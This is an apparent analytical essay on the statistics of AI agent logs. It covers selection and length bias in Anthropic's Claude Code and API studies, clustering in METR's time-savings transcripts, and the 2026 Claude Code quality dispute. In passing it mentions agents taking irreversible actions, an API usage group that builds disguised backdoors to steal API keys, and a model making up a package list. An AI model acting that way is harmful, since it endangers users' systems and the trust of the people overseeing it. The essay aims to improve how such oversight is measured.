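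The chart covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. These are unusually heavy users, and they may already have preferred auto-approval in their first week.

For example, take 1,000 new users. Of these, 800 auto-approve 15% of their sessions and leave before their fiftieth. The other 200 auto-approve 40% and stay. The early average is

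0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%

and the late average, with only the stayers left, is 40%. The curve doubles, yet nobody has come to trust the agent more.

Anyone with linked accounts can separate the two explanations:

late rate − early rate = (stayers' late rate − stayers' early rate) + (stayers' early rate − everyone's early rate)

The first bracket is the change within users, and the second is the change caused by some users leaving. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 20 percentage points. If the users who stayed had begun at 25%, 15 of the 20 points would be real change within users. Claude Code's logs contain the data for this calculation, because Anthropic can already count each account's sessions.

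Even a change in the same user's behavior may not reflect growing trust. A person's 750th session comes later in the year than their tenth, usually with a newer AI model and product version. Comparing new and experienced users in the same month would remove the differences in model and version, but it would reintroduce the difference between people who stay and people who leave. A statistical model with a separate baseline for each user and a term for each month can adjust for both problems.

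"Full auto-approval" also covers only the extreme case. According to Anthropic's product documentation, users can add rules that approve or block particular tools. Someone who has pre-approved nearly everything the agent does may have given up almost as much control as someone in full auto-approval, but their session isn't counted as such. The default has also changed since the study. Vorwerck (2026) announced in August, in *Running auto mode in production*, that Claude Code now defaults to a mode in which a classifier evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful. If the measurement were repeated now, a high share of sessions without manual approval could mean that people had kept the default, whereas before it meant that they had changed a setting.

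### Interruptions and exposure

Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run but actively monitor it, stepping in when something goes wrong.

A longer turn also gives a person more time to interrupt. If interruptions arrive at a constant rate of λ per minute, the probability that a turn with t minutes of work is interrupted is

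P = 1 − e^(−λt)

λt must be 0.0513 for P to be 5% and 0.0943, or 1.84 times as much, for P to be 9%. Making turns 1.84 times as long would therefore raise the interruption rate from 5% to 9% even if users were no more likely to interrupt in any given minute. This calculation is not a finding about Claude Code. It assumes that all turns are equally long, and if their lengths varied, turns would have to lengthen by a larger factor.

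Experienced people do seem to set off longer chains of work. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June follow-up on about 400,000 sessions, each prompt led to about five actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. If every action had the same chance of being interrupted, going from five actions to 12 would raise a 5% interruption rate to 11.6%, above the observed 9%. After controls for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9% more actions, which would raise the 5% to about 7%. The follow-up defines expertise as how well someone appears to know the task, not how many sessions they have had, so neither estimate is conclusive. They do suggest that having more actions to interrupt could explain a good part of the rise.

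The remedy is an exposure-adjusted rate:

interruptions per minute = total interruptions / total minutes of agent work

The number of interruptions per minute can be compared across turns of different lengths. It also allows for interruptions cutting turns short, since only the minutes before the interruption count. If the rate per minute is the same for both groups, recorded turns must be on average 1.8 times as long for the group that interrupted 9% of turns. Anthropic could check this directly in the Claude Code logs. Calculating the rate separately for manual and auto-approved work would be better still, because a person who is asked to approve every command can stop the agent by refusing one, and that refusal may not appear in the logs as an interruption.

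Jellyfish's results show how much the denominator can matter. Its longest turns, the top 0.1%, produced about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) per turn as those below the 90th percentile, and Jellyfish Research calls long-running agents more productive. But the longest turns last well over an hour and the median is about a minute, so commits per minute were probably no higher. The blog also reports that people were involved for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of the short ones. Turn length affects this measure too, since one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute turn.

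The number of interventions per session also depends on how many turns a session has. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The same drop in interventions would occur if sessions had 39% fewer turns and people intervened at the same rate per turn.

Experienced users auto-approve more of their sessions and interrupt more turns, but these are group averages, and the interruptions could be concentrated in the sessions that people still approve by hand. An analyst would need the interruption rate within auto-approved sessions to support the idea that people monitor auto-approved work. Not every interruption is a correction, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as responses to an agent that was slow,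 hanging or excessive, and 7% as cases where the user had received enough help to continue alone.

The band on the chart of interruptions shows a 95% Wilson score interval, a standard margin of error for a percentage. The usual formula treats every turn as an independent trial, so it leaves out the design effect, the loss of precision when many turns come from the same person. In the June study, Anthropic allowed for this effect by clustering the standard errors for actions per prompt by user and computing the intervals for different occupations on distinct accounts. Neither method would correct for exposure or for users who leave.

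### Human involvement on the public API

Claude estimated how complex the task in each API call was and whether a person was involved. It found some human involvement in 73% of all calls. The share was 87% for minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security holes.

In a manual check, Claude's labels were nearly always right when they marked no human involvement, but they sometimes marked a human as involved when none was. This can happen when a transcript contains the words of a person who isn't directing the agent, for instance when the agent's job is to moderate messages. Anthropic says to read its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because correcting these errors can only lower them.

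The figures are upper bounds only on human involvement that is visible in the call's context. According to the study's limitations section, a customer may also have people review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, and counting those people would raise the figures. The difference between the two upper bounds may also not equal the true difference. The true gap is smaller than 20 points if the mistakes are more common for simple tasks, and larger if they are more common for complex ones.

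Anthropic offers two reasons for the gap. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence. Anthropic bases the second reason on its Claude Code results because it can't directly measure how experienced its API users are. The gap could also come from counting individual tool calls. If a single fully automated deployment made a third of all complex calls and a person took part in all the rest, the share involving a person would still be 67%. That share would reflect one customer's design, and readers could infer very little from it about how people in general supervise difficult work.

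### Length-biased sampling

A random sample of calls over-represents agents that make many calls, because each call is another chance for the agent to be included. Statisticians call this length-biased or size-biased sampling. The same effect appears in people's pauses between messages to a coding agent. In the logs of SyFI TraceLab, from the same Washington project, about 90% of the time that agents spent waiting for a person fell in pauses of more than an hour, although only a tiny minority of pauses were that long. A moment of waiting chosen at random would therefore nearly always fall inside a long pause.

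Suppose 90 agents make 10 calls each and 10 agents make 1,000 each. The second group is 10% of the agents but makes 10,000 of the 10,900 calls, or 92%. The average agent makes 109 calls, but if someone picks calls at random and checks how many calls the agent behind each one made, the average will be 918.

Vardi (1982), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Presence of Length Bias*, gives the general form. If F is the distribution of lengths in the population and μ is its mean, the length-biased distribution is

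G(x) = (1 / μ) ∫₀ˣ u dF(u)

This sampling multiplies the share of each length u by u / μ. In the example, the long agents' share rises from 10% to 10% × 1,000 / 109, or 92%. Many popular sampling schemes in forestry deliberately select with probability proportional to size, as *Moment and maximum likelihood estimators for Weibull distributions* explains, and foresters allow for the resulting bias in the analysis.

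The standard correction is inverse weighting. Each sampled call j counts for 1 / nⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of calls its agent made. If yⱼ is 1 when the agent has some feature and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated share of agents with the feature is

Σ (yⱼ / nⱼ) / Σ (1 / nⱼ)

In a sample of 1,090 calls from the example, about 90 would come from short agents and 1,000 from long ones. Their total weights are 90 / 10 = 9 and 1,000 / 1,000 = 1, which restores the true shares of 90% and 10%. Estimates become less precise, however, because 90 calls now carry nine-tenths of the weight.

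To apply it, the analyst has to know nⱼ, which requires linking each call to the others from the same agent. Anthropic can't do this reliably on the public API. According to its study, the sample therefore overrepresents deployments with many sequential calls, such as repeated file edits, and reflects the volume of agent activity but not necessarily the distribution of agents or their uses.

The best-known result from the API, that software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of tool calls, depends on how many calls each agent makes. If the average software agent makes five times as many calls as the average agent elsewhere, half of all calls would come from only a sixth of agents. The stated margin of error, under 0.5%, doesn't cover this difference because it applies only to the share of calls. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*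 treats that share as a measure of adoption, and Anthropic comes close to doing the same when it writes that agents are concentrated in a single industry. They may well be, but a count of calls can't establish it, because a customer-service agent that settles a complaint in three calls is as much an agent as one that edits files all afternoon.

Partial fixes exist. The study's rules for publishing a group of calls depend on how many customers it contains, so Anthropic evidently can tell customers apart. Weighting by each customer's number of calls would estimate the share of *customers* who use agents mainly for software. An analyst could also keep only the sampled calls whose accompanying conversation history contains no earlier tool call. Each agent makes one first call, so these would be a fair but small sample of agents, about one call in 109 in the example. This method would fail where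 an agent trims its history or starts afresh halfway, and it could show what kind of work an agent had begun but not what the agent did later.

### Risk scores and rare actions

Claude also scored each API call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Anthropic's software then grouped similar actions by topic and averaged each group's scores. Most groups had low average risk. Building backdoors disguised as ordinary features to steal API keys was the highest-scoring example the study lists, at 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Displaying patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk, and routine system health checks scored 1.1.

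A group of calls whose average is near the bottom of the scale can still include some very dangerous ones. If 990 calls score 1 and ten score 10, the average is 1.09, about the same as for the system health checks. When a group's average is m, up to (m − 1) / 9 of its calls can have the maximum score. For the group that monitors email and alerts operators to urgent messages, which averages 1.7, the limit is nearly 8%. Nothing suggests that the real share is close to this limit, but the average doesn't rule it out.

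Plotting the groups by average risk and average autonomy can also hide individual calls that are high in both. The study finds few groups where both averages are high, but such calls could still be scattered through groups where most calls are low in both. Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, although Anthropic describes the scores as comparative indicators, not precise measurements.

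The software automatically drops from the chart any group with too few distinct calls or too few customers, and Anthropic acknowledges that tasks performed by only a few customers will not appear. The rule protects privacy, but it also removes the kind of use a safety team would want to find. One customer with an unusual and dangerous agent could make a hundred thousand calls and still be left out because the group had too few customers.

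Test traffic can make real use look riskier than it is. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts are security evaluations, and it can't tell whether the financial trades Claude orders really take place. The highest-risk actions may therefore be mostly tests. Tests could also skew the share of actions that appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which is 0.8%. If 5% of all actions came from tests and a tenth of those looked irreversible, tests would account for 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points, and the rate in real use would be about 0.3%. If irreversible-looking actions were rarer in tests than in real use, the overall rate would be lower than the real one.

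Even if accurate, the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a rate per call, equal to about 8,000 actions in the sample. If every call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, 8% of agents that make ten calls would take at least one irreversible action, as would 55% of those that make a hundred. But calls by the same agent are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that sends emails will do so repeatedly and an agent that only reads files never will. The share of agents that ever take an irreversible action could therefore be far lower, and measuring it would require linked sessions.

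Anthropic writes that its averages can obscure deployments at the frontier of risk and autonomy. It could publish much of the obscured information without linking calls to one another or exposing any customer. For example, it could report the share of all calls with a risk score of 7 or more, counted before grouping, which would include the rare high-risk calls inside groups that look safe. It could also report this share for all the dropped groups combined, provided they included enough customers, to show whether the privacy rule had removed mostly unusual but harmless calls or more dangerous ones.

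## Seven people and 5,305 transcripts in METR's time-savings study

Ideally, a study of how much AI speeds up programmers would randomly assign which tasks they do with AI and which without. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. It began a larger one in August, but many developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) reported the following February that this made the new results unreliable and that they probably understated the speed-up.

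In METR's *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (February 2026), Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, produced in January by seven of METR's technical staff, to estimate that they worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on these tasks as they would have without AI. The transcripts are plenty for describing these seven people, but they may provide only as much evidence about programmers in general as a few dozen independent records would.

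### How METR estimated the savings

For each person and day, Deng calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

One language model shortened the long transcripts but kept the code changes. To estimate the time without AI, a second model, GPT-5, then judged how long an experienced engineer with full context would need to produce the successful output. Its instructions were to count no time for failed or abandoned work, or for setting up the agents themselves.

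To estimate the time each person spent working with AI, Deng divided the day into 10-minute windows and added up those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts once even if the person typed to several agents, so an hour spent on three parallel sessions counts as one hour. The measure can overstate the time, because one short message counts as ten minutes, or understate it, because a window spent only reading the agent's code isn't counted.

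Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and issue reports. The judge was typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a factor of 1 from 10 or 100, the only use Deng recommends, but not 3 from 4. The 34 estimates also come from at most five people, who may each tend to guess high or low.

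### Why the factors are soft upper bounds

Deng doesn't think someone with a factor of 10 produces ten times as much value, and calls the factors soft upper bounds on productivity gains.

People choose Claude Code for tasks where they expect it to help, and the rest of their work leaves no transcript. In Deng's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with a time-savings factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where AI saves no time. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, an overall gain of 2.5 times.

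People also take on tasks they would have skipped without AI, such as building a nice-to-have tool, which is called task substitution. Of the eight code changes that one person reviewed for the validation, 3.5 were work that person wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without it. If such work had no value, a time-savings factor of 4 would fall to about 2.1. It presumably has some value, so the right correction is smaller, but the transcripts don't show by how much.

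Specialisation inflates the factors too. The judge estimates the time for a generic experienced engineer, while the staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish sooner. The judge also gave longer times than the humans did in most of the 34 comparisons. It tends to count a session as successful when someone quits without complaining, and because it processes each transcript separately, it can miss that one session undid another's work. When Deng asked several staff members to estimate their own savings on particular days, every answer was below the calculated factor.

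The bound is "soft" because some errors could make it too low. For example, someone might save even more time on AI-assisted work outside Claude Code, though Deng doubts that this applied to METR's staff.

METR later surveyed technical workers, asking separately about speed and value. The 349 respondents reported a median 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work, which is lower than nearly all the time-savings factors from the transcripts. METR gave reasons to be sceptical of even these lower figures.

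### Results for each person

| Person | Time savings factor | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Active days | Main agents running at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.62 | 11.32 | 26 | 2.32 |
| B | 6.34 | 4.05 | 19 | 1.52 |
| C | 5.08 | 3.87 | 18 | 1.40 |
| D | 3.90 | 1.98 | 11 | 1.17 |
| E | 3.33 | 2.99 | 20 | 1.19 |
| F | 3.15 | 3.19 | 20 | 1.26 |
| G | 2.11 | 1.26 | 11 | 1.05 |

Multiplying hours by days gives about 600 hours, of which A worked 49%. Deng reports each person's results separately and gives no overall average, so A's results don't outweigh the others'.

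The margins of error come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the result from each sample. Deng resampled each person's days, which keeps parallel sessions together and suits a question about one person's month. The range from 1.5 to 13 spans the resulting intervals for all seven people. Deng warns later researchers to account for parallel work and not to treat transcripts from the same person as independent.

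That warning applies to the note's other main result, that people who ran more agents at once saved more time. Deng's chart has one point per person per day, perhaps as many as 125, but they all come from seven people. The pattern doesn't depend on A alone, since the correlation across the other six people's averages is about 0.95. But those six may differ in skill or type of work, and a relation between groups need not hold within them, as Robinson's census figures showed. Deng says the data can't establish causation.

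### Randomising groups

Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign treatments to whole hospitals or villages. They often have good reason to do this. For example, health advice given to one household may reach the household next door. But people in the same village tend to have similar outcomes, whatever the treatment.

In 1978 the biostatistician Jerome Cornfield brought the issue to wide attention in the health sciences with *Randomization by group*, a three-page article for a symposium on trials of heart-disease prevention. According to the James Lind Library's *A brief history of the cluster randomized trial design*, Cornfield pointed out that trials randomized by group need their own statistical treatment to account for variation between the groups.

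Education researchers received this warning much earlier. In an article for the James Lind Library, Neil Klar and Allan Donner trace it to a 1940 textbook by E. F. Lindquist, who analysed the scores of 3,646 pupils in 24 schools. Treating the pupils as independent overstated the precision of the average score by a factor of four. Lindquist concluded that the size of such a sample depends on the number of schools, not pupils. Reviewers didn't welcome the idea, and education researchers were still debating it forty years later.

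### The design effect

Suppose a log has K clusters, such as users, with m records each. Every record has variance σ². Two records from different clusters are uncorrelated, while two from the same cluster have correlation ρ, the intracluster correlation. If σ_b² is the variance between clusters and σ_w² the variance within them, then

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

so ρ is the share of all variation that lies between clusters.

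The total for one cluster has a variance made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The overall mean is the sum of K such totals divided by Km. Its variance is therefore

K × mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (Km)² = (σ² / Km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that Km independent records would give. The second is the design effect, which Donner (1982), in *An empirical study of cluster randomization*, called "Cornfield's inflation factor". Dividing the number of records by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would be equally precise:

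effective sample size = Km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

METR's 5,305 transcripts average 758 per person. Deng didn't estimate ρ, so the two values used here are assumptions. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 38.8, and the transcripts carry as much information as about 137 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the clustering would then report a margin of error about one-sixth of the correct size. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 152, the equivalent number of independent transcripts falls to about 35, and the reported margin would be about one-twelfth of the correct size.

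| Transcripts per person | Total from seven people | Effective size at ρ = 0.05 | Effective size at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 48 | 25 |
| 100 | 700 | 118 | 34 |
| 758 | 5,305 | 137 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 70,000 | 140 | 35 |

As the number of transcripts per person (m) grows, the effective size approaches a limit of K / ρ, which for seven people is 140 at ρ = 0.05 and 35 at ρ = 0.2. Adding people raises that limit. Epoch AI, a research group, later applied Deng's method to public code changes in OpenAI's Codex project and focused on 41 official collaborators. At ρ = 0.2, the limit for 41 people is 205.

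Clustering matters only if the claim is about a wider population. An average over these seven people in January covers everyone it describes, so the differences between them add no sampling error. The formula also assumes that the clusters are a random sample. METR's staff are not a random sample of programmers, and correcting for clustering does not make them representative.

Clusters in real logs also differ in size. If cluster i has mᵢ records, its total has variance mᵢσ² × [1 + (mᵢ − 1)ρ]. Adding these up and dividing by the square of the total number of records gives a design effect of

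1 + (Σmᵢ² / Σmᵢ − 1)ρ = 1 + [(1 + CV²) × m̄ − 1]ρ

where m̄ is the average cluster size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by that average. Unequal sizes always make the pooled average less precise, because a few large clusters dominate it. Deng doesn't publish each person's number of transcripts, but if it were proportional to their hours in the table, the effective size would fall from 137 to 67 at ρ = 0.05 and from 35 to 17 at ρ = 0.2. That is what about 3.4 equally active people would provide.

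### Standard errors with few clusters

In practice analysts rarely know ρ, and they don't need it to calculate a standard error. The usual tool is the cluster-robust standard error. For a simple average ȳ over n records, its square is

(1 / n²) × Σ over clusters of [Σ over records in the cluster of (y − ȳ)]²

The clustered formula adds the deviations within each cluster before squaring, whereas the ordinary formula squares each record's deviation and then adds. If one user's sessions are all above average, their deviations therefore accumulate instead of being treated as independent.

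The analyst can also bootstrap whole clusters by drawing users with replacement, keeping all of each drawn user's sessions, recalculating the result, and repeating this a few thousand times. Resampling single sessions would repeat the original mistake of treating them as independent.

Many log metrics are ratios whose numerator and denominator both vary, such as incidents per session or METR's ratio of hours without AI to hours with it. Dividing the totals can give a very different answer from averaging the separate ratios, as with pooled and averaged incident rates.

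The delta method gives a standard error for the ratio of totals. Let yᵢ and xᵢ be cluster i's totals for the top and bottom of the ratio, and R = Σyᵢ / Σxᵢ. For small random changes, R behaves almost like a straight-line function of the two totals, which leads to

variance of R ≈ [var(y) + R² × var(x) − 2R × cov(x, y)] / (K × x̄²)

where x̄ is the average of the xᵢ. The covariance matters because users with more sessions usually have more incidents too, which makes the ratio steadier than either total.

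All three methods estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves, and seven clusters are too few to estimate it well. A dominant cluster makes the estimate worse because it pulls the average towards itself, and so appears to deviate less than it does. In a bootstrap of METR's seven people, 34% of the resamples would leave out person A. The averages over all hours would therefore fall into two groups, depending mostly on whether the resample included A. The delta method's linear approximation also becomes unreliable when the ratio's denominator is very uncertain.

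The seven factors in METR's table have a mean of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 3.2, so the standard error is 1.2. The usual multiplier of 1.96 gives a 95% interval from 2.7 to 7.4, but it assumes a large sample. For seven values, the t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.45 and a wider interval, from 2.1 to 8.0. Even this interval is too narrow for such skewed values, and it doesn't account for errors in the judge's estimates.

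*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations. METR's study would fall below that minimum if each of its seven people counted as one observation.

### Testing a safeguard by organisation

In this invented example, a vendor turns on a new safeguard for five randomly chosen organisations and leaves it off for five others. Each organisation then runs 2,000 sessions.

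| Group | Share of sessions with an incident, by organisation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard off | 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 3% |
| Safeguard on | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 3.5% | 2% |

An analyst who analyzes the data by session compares 300 incidents in 10,000 sessions with 200 in 10,000. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.22 points and a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.4 points. If the safeguard did nothing, a difference this large would arise by chance about six times in a million.

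But the vendor assigned the safeguard only ten times, not 20,000 times. Treating each organisation's rate as one observation gives a standard error of 0.91 points and an interval from a reduction of 3.1 points to an increase of 1.1. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 30% of the time, so the trial hasn't shown that the safeguard works, though it may well do so.

The design effect here is about 17, meaning that clustering multiplies the variance by about 17. An intracluster correlation of only 0.008 is enough to cause this because there are 2,000 sessions per organisation. With ten sessions per organisation, analysts could ignore a correlation that small.

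Running the trial for longer would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between organisations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 1 point, the vendor would need about 33 organisations in each group. A trial with three in each would be almost pointless. Even if every protected organisation had a lower rate than every unprotected one, the two-sided p-value would be 0.1, because 2 of the 20 possible ways to assign the safeguard would separate the groups that cleanly. With one in each group, no analysis could separate the safeguard's effect from differences between the two organisations. Lindquist made the same point about two teaching methods, each tried by a single teacher.

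The vendor could instead randomise sessions or users within each organisation. This removes differences between organisations from the comparison, but people who learn from the safeguard in one session may behave more carefully in the next, which would make the safeguard look less useful than it is. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, recommend randomising clusters only when necessary. If the vendor has to randomise whole organisations, it can record each one's incident rate beforehand and compare the changes. Organisations that start out risky usually stay risky, so this can remove much of the noise.

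### Averaging over sessions or over users

Even with a correct margin of error, an analyst still has to choose which average to report. In the earlier log with three customers, one flagged rate was 2.3% averaged over sessions and 20.3% averaged over customers. The two averages differ whenever results depend on how many records a cluster, such as a customer, has, which statisticians call informative cluster size.

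METR's figures appear to be a case of this. The mean time-savings factor over the seven people is 5.1. Weighting each person by their hours with Claude Code raises it to about 8.0, because the heaviest user, A, accounts for nearly half of the hours and also has the highest factor. The first figure is closer to what a typical colleague gains, and the second is closer to the gain in a typical hour of use.

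Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, work through the same choice for the effect of a treatment. Their invented trial has three clusters of 10 participants, where the treatment's effect is 5, and three of 100, where it is 1:

average over participants = (30 × 5 + 300 × 1) / 330 = 1.4

average over clusters = (5 + 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 3

If the clusters were organisations and the participants were sessions, a safeguard with these effects would look twice as good when averaged over organisations as when averaged over sessions. A vendor that wants to know how many incidents the safeguard would prevent in total needs the average over sessions. The average over organisations is better for judging whether the safeguard changes how a typical customer works. Kahan and colleagues make a similar distinction for a trial that aimed to improve emergency surgery.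 They recommend averaging deaths over patients, because the aim is to save lives. For whether a senior surgeon was present, they consider an average over hospitals more relevant, because that outcome measures a change in hospital practice.

Kahan and colleagues also warn that common statistical models can fail to estimate either quantity. A mixed-effects model, which gives each cluster its own baseline, weights the data to make the estimate more precise. In a simple version, cluster i gets a weight proportional to mᵢ / [1 + (mᵢ − 1)ρ]. At ρ = 0 this weights by participants, and at ρ = 1 it weights clusters equally. At ρ = 0.05, the estimate for the invented trial is about 2.2, which is neither the participant average nor the cluster average. More data of the same kind doesn't remove this bias. They recommend choosing the weights explicitly. The analyst can take a plain average over participants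 with cluster-robust errors, or calculate one summary per cluster and weight the summaries to suit the question.

How often this matters is less clear. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, re-analysed a trial of blood transfusion in six hospitals with 91 to 201 patients each. The average effect over patients differed from the average over hospitals by more than 10% for 5 of 17 outcomes. On one health score, the effect was 4.15 points averaged over patients and 2.84 over hospitals, but both intervals were wide and included zero. With six hospitals, some of these gaps could easily be chance. But the largest hospital had only about twice as many patients as the smallest, whereas A used Claude Code for about twenty times as many hours as G, so the two averages could differ much more in agent logs.

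### Clustering in model evaluations

AI researchers were slow to make these corrections in their own tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought cluster-robust standard errors to benchmarks, where related questions often come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. For one Anthropic model's results, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, which means the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM asks each of its 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies an intracluster correlation of about 0.28.

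Repeated attempts at one question also form a cluster. Miller considers a test with right-or-wrong answers in which the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking each question k times multiplies the variance of the score by (1 + 2/k) / 3, which is the design effect with ρ = 1/3, divided by k. Two attempts cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five-ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, so reducing it further requires more questions.

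Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, think Miller's methods don't go far enough, since they need large samples and agent tests can cost hundreds of dollars per task. Their software fits hierarchical Bayesian models, which group questions into subject areas and areas into broader domains. Each group's estimate is based partly on data from the other groups, especially when the group has little data of its own. This is called partial pooling. It gives a usable estimate for an area with five attempts, although the estimate will be somewhat wrong if that area is unusual.

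In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated accuracy of 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. The plain average over all items is about 78%, which they call an overestimate of overall performance because there are more than five times as many reasoning items. Their own estimate is around two-thirds, midway between the two domains. This is the same choice as between averaging over participants and averaging over clusters. The 78% is correct for this mix of items and the midpoint is correct for someone who cares equally about coding and reasoning, but neither necessarily matches the mix of work that users bring to the model.

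Having few clusters is a problem for Bayesian models too. An analyst can learn almost nothing from two domains about how much domains vary in general, so the uncertainty in the overall score depends heavily on the prior, the assumption the analyst supplies before seeing the data. One advantage of the Bayesian approach is that the analyst states the prior explicitly, so others can dispute it.

Later comparisons generally favour hierarchical models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared them with a cluster bootstrap on a test of agents. When the amount of data changed, the bootstrap's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning changed four times as much as the hierarchical model's. The US standards agency NIST found that mixed-effects models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and measured uncertainty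 more efficiently, provided the analyst specified the models well.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses the levels of its statistical model to separate execution noise, the variation among repeated attempts at the same task, from differences between tasks. A safety team could similarly divide the variation in its logs into variation between organisations, between users in an organisation, and between one user's sessions. If most of the variation is between organisations, the team should spend its next month recruiting more of them. If most is between one user's sessions, reading more sessions from existing users will still improve the estimate.

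## One engineer's logs and the Claude Code quality dispute

One engineer's logs can show whether something changed for that engineer, but they can't represent other users, however many records they contain. The usual method, a before-and-after comparison, works only if the logging and the engineer's work stayed much the same and the older records survived. In spring 2026, a public dispute over Claude Code began with a comparison that met none of these conditions.

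### From the GitHub issue to Anthropic's account

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed an issue on Claude Code's public GitHub page. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, Laurenzo wrote in the issue that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering any more. The issue included a long statistical report. Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo on the open-source AI compiler IREE, also posted the report as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

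The logs behind the analysis were Vanik's, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text from them. In the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, a user who linked to Vanik's script claimed authorship of the report. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post with several later updates, also names Vanik as the analyst and Laurenzo as the filer. Some news articles, including InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, credited the analysis to Laurenzo.

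The report covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. It compares a "good" period (30 January to 12 February) with a "degraded" one (8 to 23 March). Its main claim is that Anthropic had reduced the model's thinking (the text a model writes to work through a problem before acting), which made the agent careless. The thinking text also disappeared from Vanik's logs in early March, which the report treats as a way of hiding the reduction.

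Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April that removing the text changed the display and that the model still did the thinking. Two other changes could have reduced the amount of thinking. On 9 February, with Opus 4.6, Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think. In early March, it had lowered the default effort level from high to medium. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026) that a shortage of computing power was not the reason.

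Cherny then looked at sessions from another user who already had effort set to high. In the turns where the model had made things up, such as a list of software packages, it had done no thinking. Yet when asked about internal changes that could have caused the regression, Cherny said he knew of none, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

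| In effect | Change | Who met it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort went from high to medium | People who kept the default |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted earlier thinking on every turn | People who resumed a session after an hour's break |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction limited most final replies to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25 | People using the new instructions |

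Neither adaptive thinking nor the missing thinking text is among the three. Anthropic also said that its API was unaffected.

### Reads per edit

Vanik's best-known figure is the number of files the agent read per edit, which fell from 6.6 in the good period to 2.0 in the degraded one. This is worth measuring because an agent that edits code it hasn't read is likely to break something. The report gives only the ratio, but we can estimate the totals from its other figures. In the good period, the agent made 72 edits to files it had not recently read. These were 6.2% of all edits, so there were about 72 / 0.062 = 1,160 edits. Edits were 7.1% of tool calls, which implies about 16,400 calls.

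| Period | Days | Reads per edit | Edits | Reads | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 14 | 6.6 | 1,160 | 7,600 | 16,400 |
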